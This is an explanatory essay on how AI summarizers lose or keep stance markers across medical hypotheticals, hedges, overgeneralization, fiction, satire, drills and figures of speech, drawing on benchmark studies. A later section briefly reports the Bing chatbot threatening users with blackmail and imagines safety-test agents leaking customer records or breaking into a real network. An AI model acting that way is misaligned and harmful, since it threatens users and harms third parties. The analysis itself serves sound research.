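Medical notes contain many kinds of hypotheticals, which researchers have labelled for years. Stinard (2026), in *ClinicalBench*, gives the example of a note in which a patient denies chest pain, the patient's sister had a heart attack at 45, and the doctor will consider a statin (a cholesterol drug) if the patient's blood fats stay high. A careless summary could read "Patient with chest pain and a heart attack at 45, on a statin." Every medical term in this summary comes from the note, but it omits the only condition the patient actually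 had, high blood fats.

The 2010 i2b2 challenge, a public test for software that reads medical records, sorted mentions of medical conditions into six classes. Kocaman, Gul and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Negation Detection*, give examples and counts from its 12,592 test cases:

| Label | Example | Cases | Share (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | The patient became hypoxic (short of oxygen) | 8,622 | 68.5 |
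| Absent | No evidence of diarrhea | 2,594 | 20.6 |
| Possible | A stroke was "likely embolic" (caused by a travelling clot) | 652 | 5.2 |
| Hypothetical | Tablets to take as needed for pain | 445 | 3.5 |
| Conditional | Short of breath after one flight of stairs | 148 | 1.2 |
| Someone else's | The patient's mother had a heart attack in her 50s | 131 | 1.0 |

"Conditional" has a narrower meaning here than in grammar. The man does get short of breath on the stairs, so a summary that leaves out the stairs makes a real symptom look constant. The pain in the prescription may never occur, so a summary that says the patient is in pain could be wrong about whether there is any pain at all.

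Because the classes are so uneven, a program that labelled everything "present" would be right 68.5 percent of the time. Overall accuracy therefore hides most of what matters for stance, and it is better to compare systems class by class. Kocaman and colleagues did so, with scores from 0 to 1:

| System | Present | Absent | Possible | Hypothetical | Someone else's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on i2b2 | 0.976 | 0.975 | 0.759 | 0.911 | 0.943 |
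| BioBERT, trained on i2b2 | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.787 | 0.918 | 0.913 |
| GPT-4o | 0.937 | 0.891 | 0.692 | 0.677 | 0.805 |
| Amazon Comprehend Medical | 0.882 | 0.788 | 0.659 | 0.617 | 0.737 |
| Configurable rules | – | 0.929 | 0.708 | – | 0.835 |
| NegEx (older rules) | – | 0.897 | – | – | – |

Rule-based systems identify absent conditions well because doctors use a small set of phrases for them, such as "no" and "denies". NegEx, which looks for such phrases, scored about the same as GPT-4o. BioBERT, a model trained on biomedical text, did about as well as a Llama model more than 70 times its size. Every system had difficulty with "possible" conditions, and none scored above 0.60 on "conditional" ones.

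All the authors work for John Snow Labs, which sells software containing the trained models and the configurable rules. The comparison put GPT-4o at a disadvantage because the other models had trained on i2b2 notes, while GPT-4o had only a prompt with one example. The company had also disguised the medical terms, to protect the data, before sending the notes to GPT-4o.

GPT-4o's low score on "hypothetical" may come partly from the labels. Its prompt offered "conditional" as a separate choice, defined as contingent on another factor, which describes "tablets as needed for pain" quite well. According to the paper's notes on the results, the company merged the two labels for GPT-4o, but the number of cases suggests it removed the "conditional" ones instead. If it didn't merge the labels, it would have marked some reasonable answers as wrong.

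The best scores show that these systems are good at reading nearby markers, but not that they could follow the "if" in the dam's emergency plan. The i2b2 notes seldom require more than nearby markers, since 95 percent of the words that matter for a label are within 9 words before the condition or 15 after it. The Llama model did worse when given the whole document than when given only two sentences on either side.

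### Questions about whole patient records

Stinard's test is closer to summarizing because the facts are scattered over many notes. It has 400 questions about 43 hospital patients, on topics such as negation, uncertainty, family history and the order of events. Stinard also built a system, EpiKG, that stores each fact with one of seven labels and a tag for past, current or future. The extra label is for conditions in the patient's own past. The table shows how Claude Opus 4.6 did with different material.

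| What the model received | Correct answers (percent) |
|---|---|
| No patient notes | 21.8 |
| Passages found by matching words | 52.0 |
| Passages and stored facts without labels | 50.0 |
| The same with labels | 46.2 |
| The same with labels, selected by type of question | 60.2 |
| All the patient's notes | 59.2 |

Labels alone didn't raise the overall score. They raised scores by 22.7 points on negation and 15.0 points on uncertainty, but lowered them on questions about past conditions and the order of events. When the system also used the labels to choose facts that suited the question, it did about as well as the model with all the notes.

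In the paper's main result, two outside physicians both accepted 46 percent of the full system's answers but only 24 percent of the answers from the model alone. The model alone had seen no patient notes, so the comparison shows that patient information helps, but not that the labels do.

A more serious problem with the scores in the table is that a program assigned them by looking for keywords and, in most categories, didn't check whether an answer affirmed or denied the condition. The program agreed with a physician's judgement only 54 percent of the time. Stinard also found defects in 56 percent of the reference answers, mainly because the labelling software took "history of CHF" (congestive heart failure) to mean that the condition was over, while doctors use the phrase for a chronic one. Eight reference answers attributed a relative's disease to the patient.

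So the answer key contained some of the errors the test was designed to catch. Those errors are better evidence of how easily software loses these distinctions than the percentages are of how well Opus 4.6 reads. Stinard, who disclosed all this, also founded a company that is exploring products based on the system.

Neither study counts how often a summary reports a planned treatment as one the patient received. The six i2b2 labels apply to conditions, so they can mark the sister's heart attack but not the statin the doctor was considering. John Snow Labs offers another model with a "planned" label, and reports a score of 0.82 for that label.

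### How "may" becomes "is"

*From 'May' to 'Is'* has the closest evidence on medical rewriting. In one example, a radiology report gives lung disease as one possible explanation for an enlarged space behind the breastbone, but a small Qwen model's paraphrase presents the disease as the cause. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase might start treating the patient for lung disease.

The researchers measured the change in certainty c between a source and its rewrite:

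change = c(rewrite) − c(source)

They had GPT-5.4 mini compare the two texts in both orders, without telling it which was the original, and counted how often the rewrite sounded more or less certain. They didn't score c directly. The table gives the results, in percent of rewrites, for the largest model they tested from each of three companies. The news task was to rewrite a scientific finding in the style of *The New York Times*, and the radiology task was to paraphrase a sentence.

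| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | Radiology: more certain | Radiology: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

All three models strengthened the claim in about one radiology sentence in six. In news, the models differed in whether they more often strengthened or weakened claims, and GPT-5.4 weakened them twice as often as it strengthened them.

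These figures include small changes, such as replacing "may" with "probably", which changes only how strongly the text commits to the claim. Dropping "may" altogether is frame loss, because it turns a possibility into a literal report. The method doesn't separate these two kinds of change, and people don't agree well on such comparisons. However, the judge matched the average opinion of 129 human raters better than a typical rater did.

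Paraphrasing a text repeatedly can also strengthen more of its claims. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, each time working from its previous version, 20 percent sounded more certain after one round and 40 percent after five. This could matter in hospitals if software repeatedly rewrites the same note.

The problem was much smaller in whole radiology reports, where certainty changed in 2 to 5 percent of sentences. When models summarized, paraphrased or simplified scientific abstracts, certainty changed in 15 to 25 percent of claims, and most of those changes were increases. These results come from five smaller models, and the researchers haven't checked the whole-document method against human ratings.

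They also tested whether models are more likely to strengthen claims they believe, and found no meaningful link. This differs from the experiments with false documents, perhaps because ordinary scientific findings seldom provoke strong disagreement. Models may also strengthen claims out of stylistic habit. In the news task, some replaced cautious verbs with phrases such as "scientists have discovered".

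When models were told to preserve certainty, keep the meaning and invent nothing, the share of news rewrites that changed a claim's certainty fell from 64 to 42 percent. The remaining changes raised certainty about as often as they lowered it, so the bias nearly disappeared.

Informal hedges may be the easiest to lose. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that shortened transcripts of Japanese medical videos tended to lose conversational hedges more than formal ones. Some of the lost words may have been hesitation, which a summary should cut, but phrases like "I guess" sometimes express real doubt.

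### Findings that grow in the summary

A summary can also keep a finding as fact and make it cover too much. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for three such changes in 4,900 summaries by 10 models:

| Change | Original | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| From a particular group to people in general | In patients having hip or knee surgery for arthritis, aspirin led to more blood clots than enoxaparin | Enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after such surgery |
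| From past to present | Coffee "did not result in" more of a type of early heartbeat | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them |
| From description to advice | The results support a Mediterranean diet for certain patients | The diet "should be considered" as the preferred one |

They called a conclusion generalized if it had any of the broader forms. Some originals already contained one, so the main measure was a difference:

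overgeneralization = share of summaries with a generalized conclusion − share of originals with one

The researchers tried a simple request for a summary, a request to work step by step, and a request to avoid inaccuracies. The table gives the overgeneralization rate on 100 medical abstracts, in percentage points, for four models they tested in March 2025.

| Model | Simple | Step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
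|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

Asking for accuracy made generalized conclusions more likely for every model in the table except Claude, and nearly doubled the odds of one over all the models combined. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model to avoid inaccuracies may cause them, much as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one, but they haven't tested this.

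They also compared summaries of 100 medical articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries that experts had written for a medical journal's readers. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this doesn't mean such conclusions were five times as common. If 20 percent of the experts' summaries had one, about 55 percent of the models' summaries would. The experts were writing for other doctors, and a press office might have generalized more than they did.

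Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random, reduced overgeneralization in this study. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, however, the lowest temperature increased changes in certainty. The studies used different models and measured different things, so there is no good reason yet to recommend a low or high temperature for faithful summaries in general.

Widening a finding is mainly an error of scope, meaning the people, places and times a claim covers. Stance is whether the text presents the claim as true, and who makes it. "The siren woke 30 of the 40 residents in the test" and "Sirens wake people" are both literal reports, and the second is just broader. Changing the tense can be an even milder error, since many people would use "does not increase" for a past result without meaning to generalize.

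Advice is the main overlap with stance. If a study reports only that a diet helped some patients, a summary that says the researchers recommend the diet attributes a claim to them that they didn't make. In the table's example, the original already supported using the diet, so the summary changed the meaning only slightly.

Overgeneralizing and losing doubt can occur separately. Suppose an abstract says that a drug "may have lowered" blood pressure in 60 patients. The summary "The drug may lower blood pressure" keeps the doubt but counts as an overgeneralization. "The drug lowered blood pressure in 60 patients" loses the doubt but doesn't count as an overgeneralization.

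## Do models keep fiction, satire and simulation apart from report?

An "if" makes a few sentences hypothetical, but every sentence in a novel, a spoof or a training exercise can be pretence. The only marker may be a label on the cover or a line at the top that the summarizer never receives. People learn to handle pretence very early, in games. Most theories of how they do this are about toddlers and novelists, but the theories are a good guide to what a summarizer has to get right.

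### How a child pretends without being fooled

Most children start to pretend between 18 and 24 months. Leslie (1987), in *Pretense and Representation*, asked why pretending doesn't ruin what they are learning about the world at the same age.

If a child pretending that a shell is a cup linked her idea of a cup to the shell, she would count shells as cups from then on. She couldn't play the game again, because she would now believe the shell was a cup. Watching other people pretend would be just as harmful. A toddler who believed her mother was making a real phone call on a banana would form mistaken ideas about bananas, her mother or both.

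Leslie concluded that the mind must keep pretend representations "quarantined" from the ones that record how things are. The mechanism he proposed, decoupling, works much like quotation. The child's mind copies a representation of what she sees, "this is a banana", and puts the copy in something like quotation marks. Inside the marks, the expression loses its usual connection with the world, so she can change it to "this banana is a telephone" without affecting what she knows about bananas. The full representation has three parts:

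agent – PRETEND – "this banana is a telephone"

These are close to the holder, frame and content that a summarizer has to track. The agent can be the child or somebody else, which is why Leslie thinks pretending and understanding other people's pretence depend on the same ability.

He added that a conclusion drawn from a pretend premise stays inside the quotation marks too. A child who has poured pretend tea into an empty cup can turn the cup over and use her ordinary knowledge of liquids to infer that the table is wet, but the wet table is also pretend. The same rule should apply to summaries. If the dam has failed in a drill, and a summarizer infers that the road below it is under water, the flooded road is part of the drill too.

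In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, Nichols and Stich instead proposed that the mind has a separate workspace, the Possible World Box, in addition to its stores of beliefs and desires. A game starts when a player puts a premise in the box, such as "we are in a restaurant". The mind then adds the player's other beliefs, except those that conflict with the premise, which are removed by the same mechanism that revises our beliefs when we learn something new. Ordinary reasoning works out the consequences, and a further component adds details that can't be inferred, such as what the diner orders.

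This explains why people bring so much of the real world into a game of pretend. Nichols and Stich asked ten college students to act out scenes. One pretend cashier charged $4.85 for an imaginary fast-food order, took $20 in play money and gave the correct change, $15.15.

Much less carries over from the game into real life. All the students said they had never thought they were really in a restaurant. But people do remember what they pretended, and imagining danger can cause something very like real fear.

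The two theories disagree about how the mind separates pretence from belief, but both require the pretended content to stay out of the player's beliefs while remaining available, so that the player can remember it, reason about it and report it later.

### What makes a text fiction

Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, applied the idea of pretending to novels. He compared a *New York Times* report about property taxes with the opening of an Iris Murdoch novel, in which a young officer potters about a garden near Dublin in 1916. Nearly all the words in both have their literal meanings. But the reporter makes assertions, so she commits herself to their truth and must believe them and be able to give evidence for them. Murdoch has none of these obligations because she is openly pretending to make assertions, as someone might in charades, without trying to deceive anyone.

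Searle concluded that a text is fiction because of its author's intention, not because of any feature of its wording or grammar. Conventions that readers share make this kind of pretending possible, and someone who didn't know them would think novels were lies.

Searle's claim is about what makes a text fiction, and a summarizer that receives only the text can still find good evidence of fiction in the wording. Murdoch's novel begins with the officer's private thought, "Ten more glorious days without horses!", and few factual reports open with a private thought. A summarizer most needs a label when a text imitates a report, as a good spoof does, because the evidence from wording is weakest then.

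Searle also separated fiction from figures of speech. A philosopher who calls Hegel "a dead horse on the philosophical market" is making a serious claim in nonliteral words. In "Once upon a time there lived a wise king," the words are literal but the claim isn't serious.

According to Bergman and Franzén, in *The Force of Fictional Discourse*, the alternative to Searle's view is that a fictional statement prescribes something for the reader to make-believe. Lewis (1983), persuaded by the philosopher Kendall Walton's work, describes storytelling in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* as a cooperative game with at least two roles. The storyteller pretends to pass on information, and the audience pretends to learn it. The game's conventions can extend beyond a single story. Readers combine what they pretend to learn from several tales, so they can take it that a dragon breathes fire even if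 its own tale hardly mentions it.

On this view, when a summary begins "In the novel", readers understand that they are meant to join in the make-believe. Without those words, they will think they are learning history.

### What may leave the story

"Sherlock Holmes was a brilliant detective" is a good answer in a quiz, although there was no such detective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a promising explanation, which is that we understand the sentence as if it began "In the Holmes stories". Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, defined what such a prefix means:

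"In fiction f, A" is true if A is true in the worlds most like ours where someone tells f as known fact.

A world here is a complete way that things could have been. (Lewis also considered comparing these worlds with the world as the author's community believed it to be.)

Under the definition, facts about the real world can also be true in a story. If a Holmes story never names the river that runs through London, the river is still the Thames in that story, because it is the Thames in the most similar worlds. So a summarizer can use general knowledge to make sense of a novel, just as the pretend cashier used arithmetic.

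Taking facts out of a story is riskier, but Lewis thought it could be done. An author and readers may share an understanding that the story won't depart from what the author believes about general matters. A reader can then learn facts about London from a novel by someone who knows the city. A story can also lead readers to notice something they already had plenty of evidence for. But authors can be mistaken or exploit the understanding to deceive people. And readers who already have a lot of misleading evidence for a false idea may believe it once a story presents it.

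Fiction therefore makes two demands on a reader. One is quarantine. The other is knowing what may be carried over to the actual world.

A summarizer can report invented events as fact or miss the facts that a work of fiction contains. Suppose a thriller is set in the town with the dam. In the story, a saboteur jams the spillway and the water reaches the school. In an afterword, the author says that the plot is invented but the school really stands below the dam. A summary that reports the sabotage as news fails at quarantine. A summary that begins "In the novel, a school stands below a dam" avoids that error but omits the author's statement that the school is real. Calling the school fictional would be false framing.

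Stories can also contain other stories. Lewis discussed a song whose singer plays Ugly Dave, an old stockman who boasts that he is "duke of every blasted thing". Dave is lying, so the summary "In the song, Dave is the best at everything" is wrong, even though it mentions the song. It should say that, in the song, Dave claims to be the best at everything. Lewis admitted that he couldn't explain how pretending to pretend differs from pretending. People seem to have no trouble telling them apart, though, and comedians who speak in character rely on this.

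### Does a model need anything like this inside?

These theories are about minds that have beliefs, and it isn't obvious that a language model has any. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that it doesn't, at least in the literal sense. A chatbot is a model that continues a text in which one character is a helpful assistant. When it answers "Paris" to a question about the capital of France, it is staying in character. On this view, "it is role-play all the way down", so the model has no beliefs about the actual world that pretence could contaminate. Whether it keeps fiction apart from report then depends only on whether its summaries do.

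Their example is the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object chooses one and sticks to it. A chatbot may play the game properly without ever choosing an object, just by keeping its answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits just as well. Shanahan and colleagues note that a hidden internal monologue would change this, because the model could write the object down. Models that reason in writing before they answer could write down a frame in the same way.

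Leslie observed that the same behaviour can come from different internal states, which is a reason to examine a model's internal states as well as its summaries. A toddler who pushes a toy car and makes engine noises may be pretending to drive, or may just have learned that this is what people do with toy cars. Friedman and Leslie (2007) argue that pretence "eludes purely behavioral description". Similarly, a model that writes "in the novel" may have kept track throughout that the text is fiction, or may have copied the phrase from a label. The summary would be the same in both cases unless the label were removed.

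We can ask whether models have something like Nichols and Stich's boxes without deciding whether models have beliefs. The boxes stand for groups of states with similar causes and effects, wherever they are in the brain, and a model could have states that play such a role. The content of a story would then affect the model's answers about the story but not its answers about the world, and researchers could test this by asking both kinds of question. Reading a summary is enough to grade it, but knowing what produced the good summaries helps predict how a model will treat a text unlike those in the test.

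### Fictional statements in 21 models

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) examined the answers and internal activity of 21 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They used true statements, false statements and two kinds that are neither true nor false of the real world. Fictional statements came from well-known stories. For example, "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" refers to the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob. Synthetic statements used made-up names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

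In the test of behaviour, the researchers put 100 fictional or synthetic statements in front of a question about a true one. The model had to say whether the last statement was true, false or neither. The main measure was:

retraction rate = true statements the model no longer calls true / true statements it called true at first

The table gives the median rate, in percent, for the 21 models in two of the three subject areas. The range for synthetic statements covers two ways of making up the names.

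| Statements before the question | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional | 27 | 34 |
| Synthetic | 51–53 | 49–67 |

After a list of fictional places like Bikini Bottom, a typical model stopped accepting about a quarter of the real locations it had accepted before. This looks like a failure to quarantine fiction, though an unexpected one, because doubt spread to real places. The measure doesn't show whether the models accepted the fictional statements. In a summary, casting doubt on real statements would be closer to false framing than to frame loss.

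Some of this could be a reasonable response to the prompt, because the question came straight after 100 lines about places that don't exist, and the last city might have been invented too. A person might ask whether the question was still about invented places, but the models could only choose one of three answers.

The fictional statements did less damage than the synthetic ones, probably because the stories were in the models' training data. If this also holds for summaries, a famous novel should be easier for models to distinguish from fact than a recent spoof or the script of a local drill. People are more likely to need summaries of the latter two.

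The researchers also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to sort true statements from the rest using a model's internal activity. When they retrained it with the fictional or synthetic statements labelled as true, retraction rates were below 8 percent in every subject area. These low rates are weak evidence that models represent fiction separately from fact, or that their internal records of real facts are stable even when their answers aren't, because training a probe to accept more statements does little to make it reject those it already accepted.

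### Jokes repeated as advice and news

The best-known cases of satire repeated as fact come from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Shortly after their full release in 2024, they included advice to put glue on pizza and eat rocks. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) traces both to joke posts on Reddit and articles in the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, which Google's Gemini model had treated as factual. Google still had the feature turned off for those searches in July 2025.

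Both pieces of advice are absurd, and most people would have recognized them as jokes for that reason alone. A summarizer that doesn't use this clue needs another, and the wording of the posts contained none. A forum joke about glue has the same form as real cooking advice, as we would expect from Searle's account.

On 4 June 2025, as part of the EBU's study of news answers, Radio France asked Gemini in French whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and told it to use Radio France sources. Gemini replied that, according to a Radio France segment called "Charline Explodes the Facts", Musk had "allegedly" done so. It then quoted a lewd joke about Musk's right arm from the segment, but didn't mention that the segment was satire.

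This wasn't the answer's only fault, as EBU researchers describe:

- The link beside the Radio France material led to a video from *The Telegraph*, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information in the answer.
- Gemini changed a quotation. In Radio France's transcript, the comedian says in the past tense that it wasn't a "coucou nazi" (a Nazi hello), with quotation marks around those two words. Gemini put the remark in the present tense, dropped the inner quotation marks and added "non, non".
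- The answer stated that the gesture was one of Musk's appeals to white supremacist, antisemitic and conspiracist communities, and gave a Wikipedia page as the source. That page attributed the view to "some media outlets" and cited an article in *Le Monde* that only subscribers can read.

Gemini wrote "allegedly" and named the programme, so the EBU researchers' description of the satire as presented as fact is slightly too strong. In a way, these details made the error worse, because a source, a hedge and a quotation are the usual signs of careful reporting, and together they turned a comedian's joke into an allegation by a public broadcaster. Radio France's evaluator objected that the chatbot spread false information in the broadcaster's name without saying that it came from a humorous source.

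A summarizer could still have used some information from the segment. Satire is usually about real people and events, and this segment was about a gesture that Musk really made in public. It was evidence that people were arguing and joking about the gesture, but it couldn't establish what Musk meant by it, which was the question.

The request for the broadcaster's own sources probably made the mistake more likely, as with other answers in the study. A model can also make the opposite mistake, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did when it called earnest documents parodies. So making models more likely to classify a text as a joke isn't enough.

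### The SMeL test

Ahdritz and Kleiman's test, whose name is short for Synthetic Media Literacy, measures whether models can leave out material from sources they shouldn't trust, including fiction. GPT-4o wrote documents in the style of seven sources, from *Encyclopedia Britannica* to fan fiction and unsigned conspiracy texts. The subjects were invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, so no model could know about them from training. Each document came with a web address showing its supposed source.

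In one example, an encyclopedia article gives an agency's annual budget as $11 billion, but a mother in a piece of fan fiction, worrying about her son's care, remembers reading that the agency has $9.5 billion.

The test has three tasks. In each, the prompt tells the model to judge its sources and disregard any that aren't trustworthy:

- The model answers a question when only an untrustworthy document contains an answer. It should say that it doesn't know.
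- It answers a question on which a good source and a bad one disagree. It should follow the good one.
- It writes a factual summary from a good source and a bad one that contain different facts. It should leave out the fact from the bad one.

The table shows the errors with fan fiction as the bad source and *Britannica* as the good one, in percent.

| Model | Answered from fan fiction alone | Wrong when the sources disagreed | Used fan fiction in the summary |
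|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 24.3 | 29.5 |
| o4-mini | 96.7 | 2.3 | 33.5 |
| o3 | 99.8 | 2.8 | 48.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

OpenAI's o3 nearly always followed *Britannica* when the sources disagreed, but when the sources didn't conflict, almost half of its summaries contained something from the story. Ahdritz and Kleiman report that all the models could say which sources were more reliable when asked, but the models didn't apply this judgement consistently in their own writing.

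In one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures, the sources were a Wikipedia-style article and a fan fiction story about the same agency. The model wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is creative writing and that it should use the story only if another source supported it. No other source did, but the model then drafted a sentence saying that the agency "may also administer programs, such as grants". The final summary gave the programme its name from the story, the Climate Resilience Grant Program. The model had correctly labelled the story as fiction at the start, but the summary dropped that label. In Leslie's terms, a premise from inside the quotation marks had led to a conclusion outside them.

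Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that the problem begins in pre-training, where documents aren't labeled by source, so models have to tell sources apart mainly by clues such as style. One possible remedy is to include each document's web address during training. Other researchers have tried this with small models.

### Is ignoring a source the same as quarantine?

If a summary presents a grant programme from a story as real, the model has failed to keep fiction apart from report, and the test detects this. But a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can keep them apart.

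A model could get a perfect score by deleting the fan fiction before writing its summary, but quarantine requires keeping the content and its label together. A child who has pretended to pour tea can say afterwards which cup was "full", and someone who asks for a summary of a story wants to know what happens in it. The scoring rule may even penalize a model for keeping content and label together. It counts a summary as an error if it contains the story's fact, which would seem to include one that says, "In a fan fiction story, the agency runs a grant programme." That sentence doesn't help somebody who asked for facts only, but it makes no stance error because it labels the claim as fiction.

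The test also treats fiction as a kind of unreliable text, but summaries should handle the two differently. The writer of a conspiracy text usually means it, so a summary should attribute the claims to the writer. A novelist isn't making claims of that kind, so "the author says that the agency has $9.5 billion" would attribute the claim to the wrong person.

The test also doesn't allow any facts to be carried over from fiction. Someone writing a realistic story about a government agency may well look up its budget, so the figure in the story could be accurate. But the agencies in the test don't exist and the prompt rules out untrustworthy sources, so leaving the number out is the right answer there.

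The results for Reddit may be the most relevant to the advice about glue. When Gemini 2.5 Pro summarized *Britannica* alongside a Reddit post, it used the post 57.3 percent of the time, compared with 6.7 percent for fan fiction. Ahdritz and Kleiman count Reddit among the sources that are potentially trustworthy but likely to contain jokes, anecdotes and misinformation, so using a post isn't always a mistake. But the result suggests that a model can be good at excluding fiction when the web address identifies it and still be likely to repeat a joke from a site that also has serious posts.

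The models tested date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and those that reason before answering did better overall than those that don't. Ahdritz and Kleiman also warn that GPT-4o's imitations may differ from real fan fiction, and that models sometimes suspected the facts were made up. Another language model graded the summaries. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain for models of late 2026. The pattern is more interesting than the percentages because it distinguishes recognizing that a source is fiction from summarizing it accordingly.

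### Drills, role-play and tests

A drill is harder to summarize than a novel because real people take part in it, and some of what they do is real. A child who pretends to spill tea really turns the cup over. Here is an invented log from the dam drill:

> Drill starts at 9:00. Dam has failed, 9:04. Three boats sent to the school. Twelve pupils on the roof, 9:10. Drill paused at 9:15, volunteer has cut her hand. Drill resumed at 9:30. Bridge is gone, 9:40. Boat 2's radio not working. Drill ends at 10:15.

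The dam failure and the missing bridge are part of the drill. The cut hand is real, as the pause shows, and the broken radio probably is too, though the organisers might have planned it to make the exercise harder. The boats really went to the school, but there was no flood.

"The town has lost its bridge" would be an obvious frame loss. A subtler error is "In a simulated flood, rescuers reached twelve pupils on a roof and a volunteer cut her hand." This keeps the frame but wrongly includes the injury in it, so readers will probably think the injury was scripted. A better summary would be "In a drill on Tuesday, boats practised a rescue at the school. A volunteer was hurt for real, and one boat reported a broken radio."

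Long logs add another risk, because software may split them into pieces and have a model summarize each one. If the piece that describes the bridge collapse doesn't contain the word "drill", nothing in the model's input would show that the bridge is still standing. The error would come from how the software split the log, but the summary would still mislead readers.

Role-play with chatbots raises a similar problem. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users with blackmail and claimed to be in love with one. Shanahan and colleagues explain such behaviour as a model playing parts common in fiction, such as the rejected lover or the rogue machine. But a summary of such a conversation shouldn't describe it as role-play unless somebody in the conversation set one up. That explanation is the researchers' theory, and including it would give the threat a frame that the transcript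 doesn't have. If the user had asked the chatbot to play a villain, omitting that request would be frame loss.

Transcripts of safety tests are hard to summarize because testers may invent a company and its customers, while the commands that an AI agent gives are its actual output. "The agent emailed customer records to a rival firm" reports a data leak that never happened. "The agent pretended to email customer records" is also wrong, because nothing suggests that the agent was pretending. The summary should say that the records and the rival were part of a test, and that the agent tried to send the email. Shanahan and colleagues make a related point about agents that can use tools such as email. If the email goes to a real person, it hardly matters to that person whether the agent was only playing a part.

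Participants can be wrong about whether a setting is simulated. Suppose testers tell an AI agent that it is in a simulation, but they have connected it to the internet by mistake, and it breaks into a real company's network. A summary that begins "In a simulation, the agent broke into a company's network" repeats the testers' description but wrongly presents a real break-in as simulated. If the log contains signs of the mistake, such as an email from the company's staff, the summary should say that the testers described the setting as a simulation but that the log suggests it was real. If the agent ignored such signs during the test, that would be an error in how it acted and wouldn't show how well it could summarize the log afterwards.

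## Do models keep figures of speech and stand-ins apart from the literal thing?

The words "dam has failed" mean the same in a drill as in a real flood, but a figure of speech uses words nonliterally to make a serious claim, as Searle pointed out. When a councillor calls a repair bill a tidal wave, a summary should report the claim about money. A stand-in, such as a mannequin in the drill, is described in ordinary words but represents something else.

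### What a summary should keep from a figure of speech

Here is an invented report of a council meeting:

> A councillor said the repair bill was a tidal wave heading for the town. The mayor said last year's quarrel over the spillway was water under the bridge. The treasurer looked at a price of $9 million for a new gate and said, "What a bargain."

The councillor uses a metaphor, which describes one thing as if it were another. The mayor uses an idiom, a fixed phrase whose meaning readers can't work out from its separate words. The treasurer is being ironic. We can record all three with the same four fields as before:

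| Words | Content | Holder | Commitment | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a tidal wave heading for the town" | The repair bill will be huge | A councillor | Certain | "said" |
| "water under the bridge" | The quarrel is over | The mayor | Certain | "said" |
| "What a bargain" | The gate costs too much | The treasurer | Certain | "said" |

The content column records what each speaker meant. If it recorded the literal content instead, such as a wave heading for the town, the commitment would be "none" and the frame would be "metaphor". The intended meaning is more useful for checking summaries, because a summary can drop the figure of speech and still be faithful, as in "A councillor warned that the repairs would be very expensive".

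Copying the whole figure of speech is usually safe too, since readers of "A councillor called the repair bill a tidal wave" can interpret it themselves. Copying only part of it can mislead them. "A councillor said that a tidal wave was heading for the town" attributes the original words to the right person but turns a complaint about money into a flood warning. "The treasurer called the new gate a bargain" leaves out the irony and so reports the opposite of the treasurer's opinion.

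### Irony as echo or pretence

According to the traditional account, an ironic speaker means the opposite of what they say. This fits the treasurer and an example of sarcasm in *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), where someone responds to a dull remark with "What a clever idea!" But it doesn't explain why some false remarks are ironic and others are just puzzling. The philosopher Paul Grice imagined someone who points at a car with a broken window and says that all its windows are intact. The listener can see that the opposite is true but won't find the remark ironic.

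Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson proposed an explanation in 1981. They argued that an ironic speaker echoes a thought they attribute to someone else, or to people in general, and shows that they reject it. They treated this echoing as a kind of mention. Nobody had suggested that the car's windows were intact, so the speaker had nothing to echo. If the owner had just boasted that cars were safe on that street, the same remark would be ironic. The treasurer may be echoing the supplier's sales pitch or the council's hopes.

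The psychologists Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig replied in 1984 that irony is a form of pretence. The speaker pretends to be a foolish person talking to a naive listener, and expects the real audience to recognize the pretence. They pointed to Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, which recommends that poor Irish families sell their children as food. Nobody had seriously suggested this, so it's hard to say whose thought Swift was echoing. A defender of the echo account could answer that Swift was echoing a cold way of reasoning about the poor.

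For a summarizer, the accounts differ mainly in whether someone else held the view the treasurer voices. If the treasurer is echoing the supplier, the supplier did call the gate a bargain, and a summary could say so if the report gave evidence of it. If the treasurer is only pretending, "The supplier called the gate a bargain" would be an invention. Either way, the treasurer isn't committed to the literal words. The echo account also suggests that if software cuts the sales pitch to shorten a transcript, it may remove the best clue that the treasurer's reply was ironic.

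### Scare quotes

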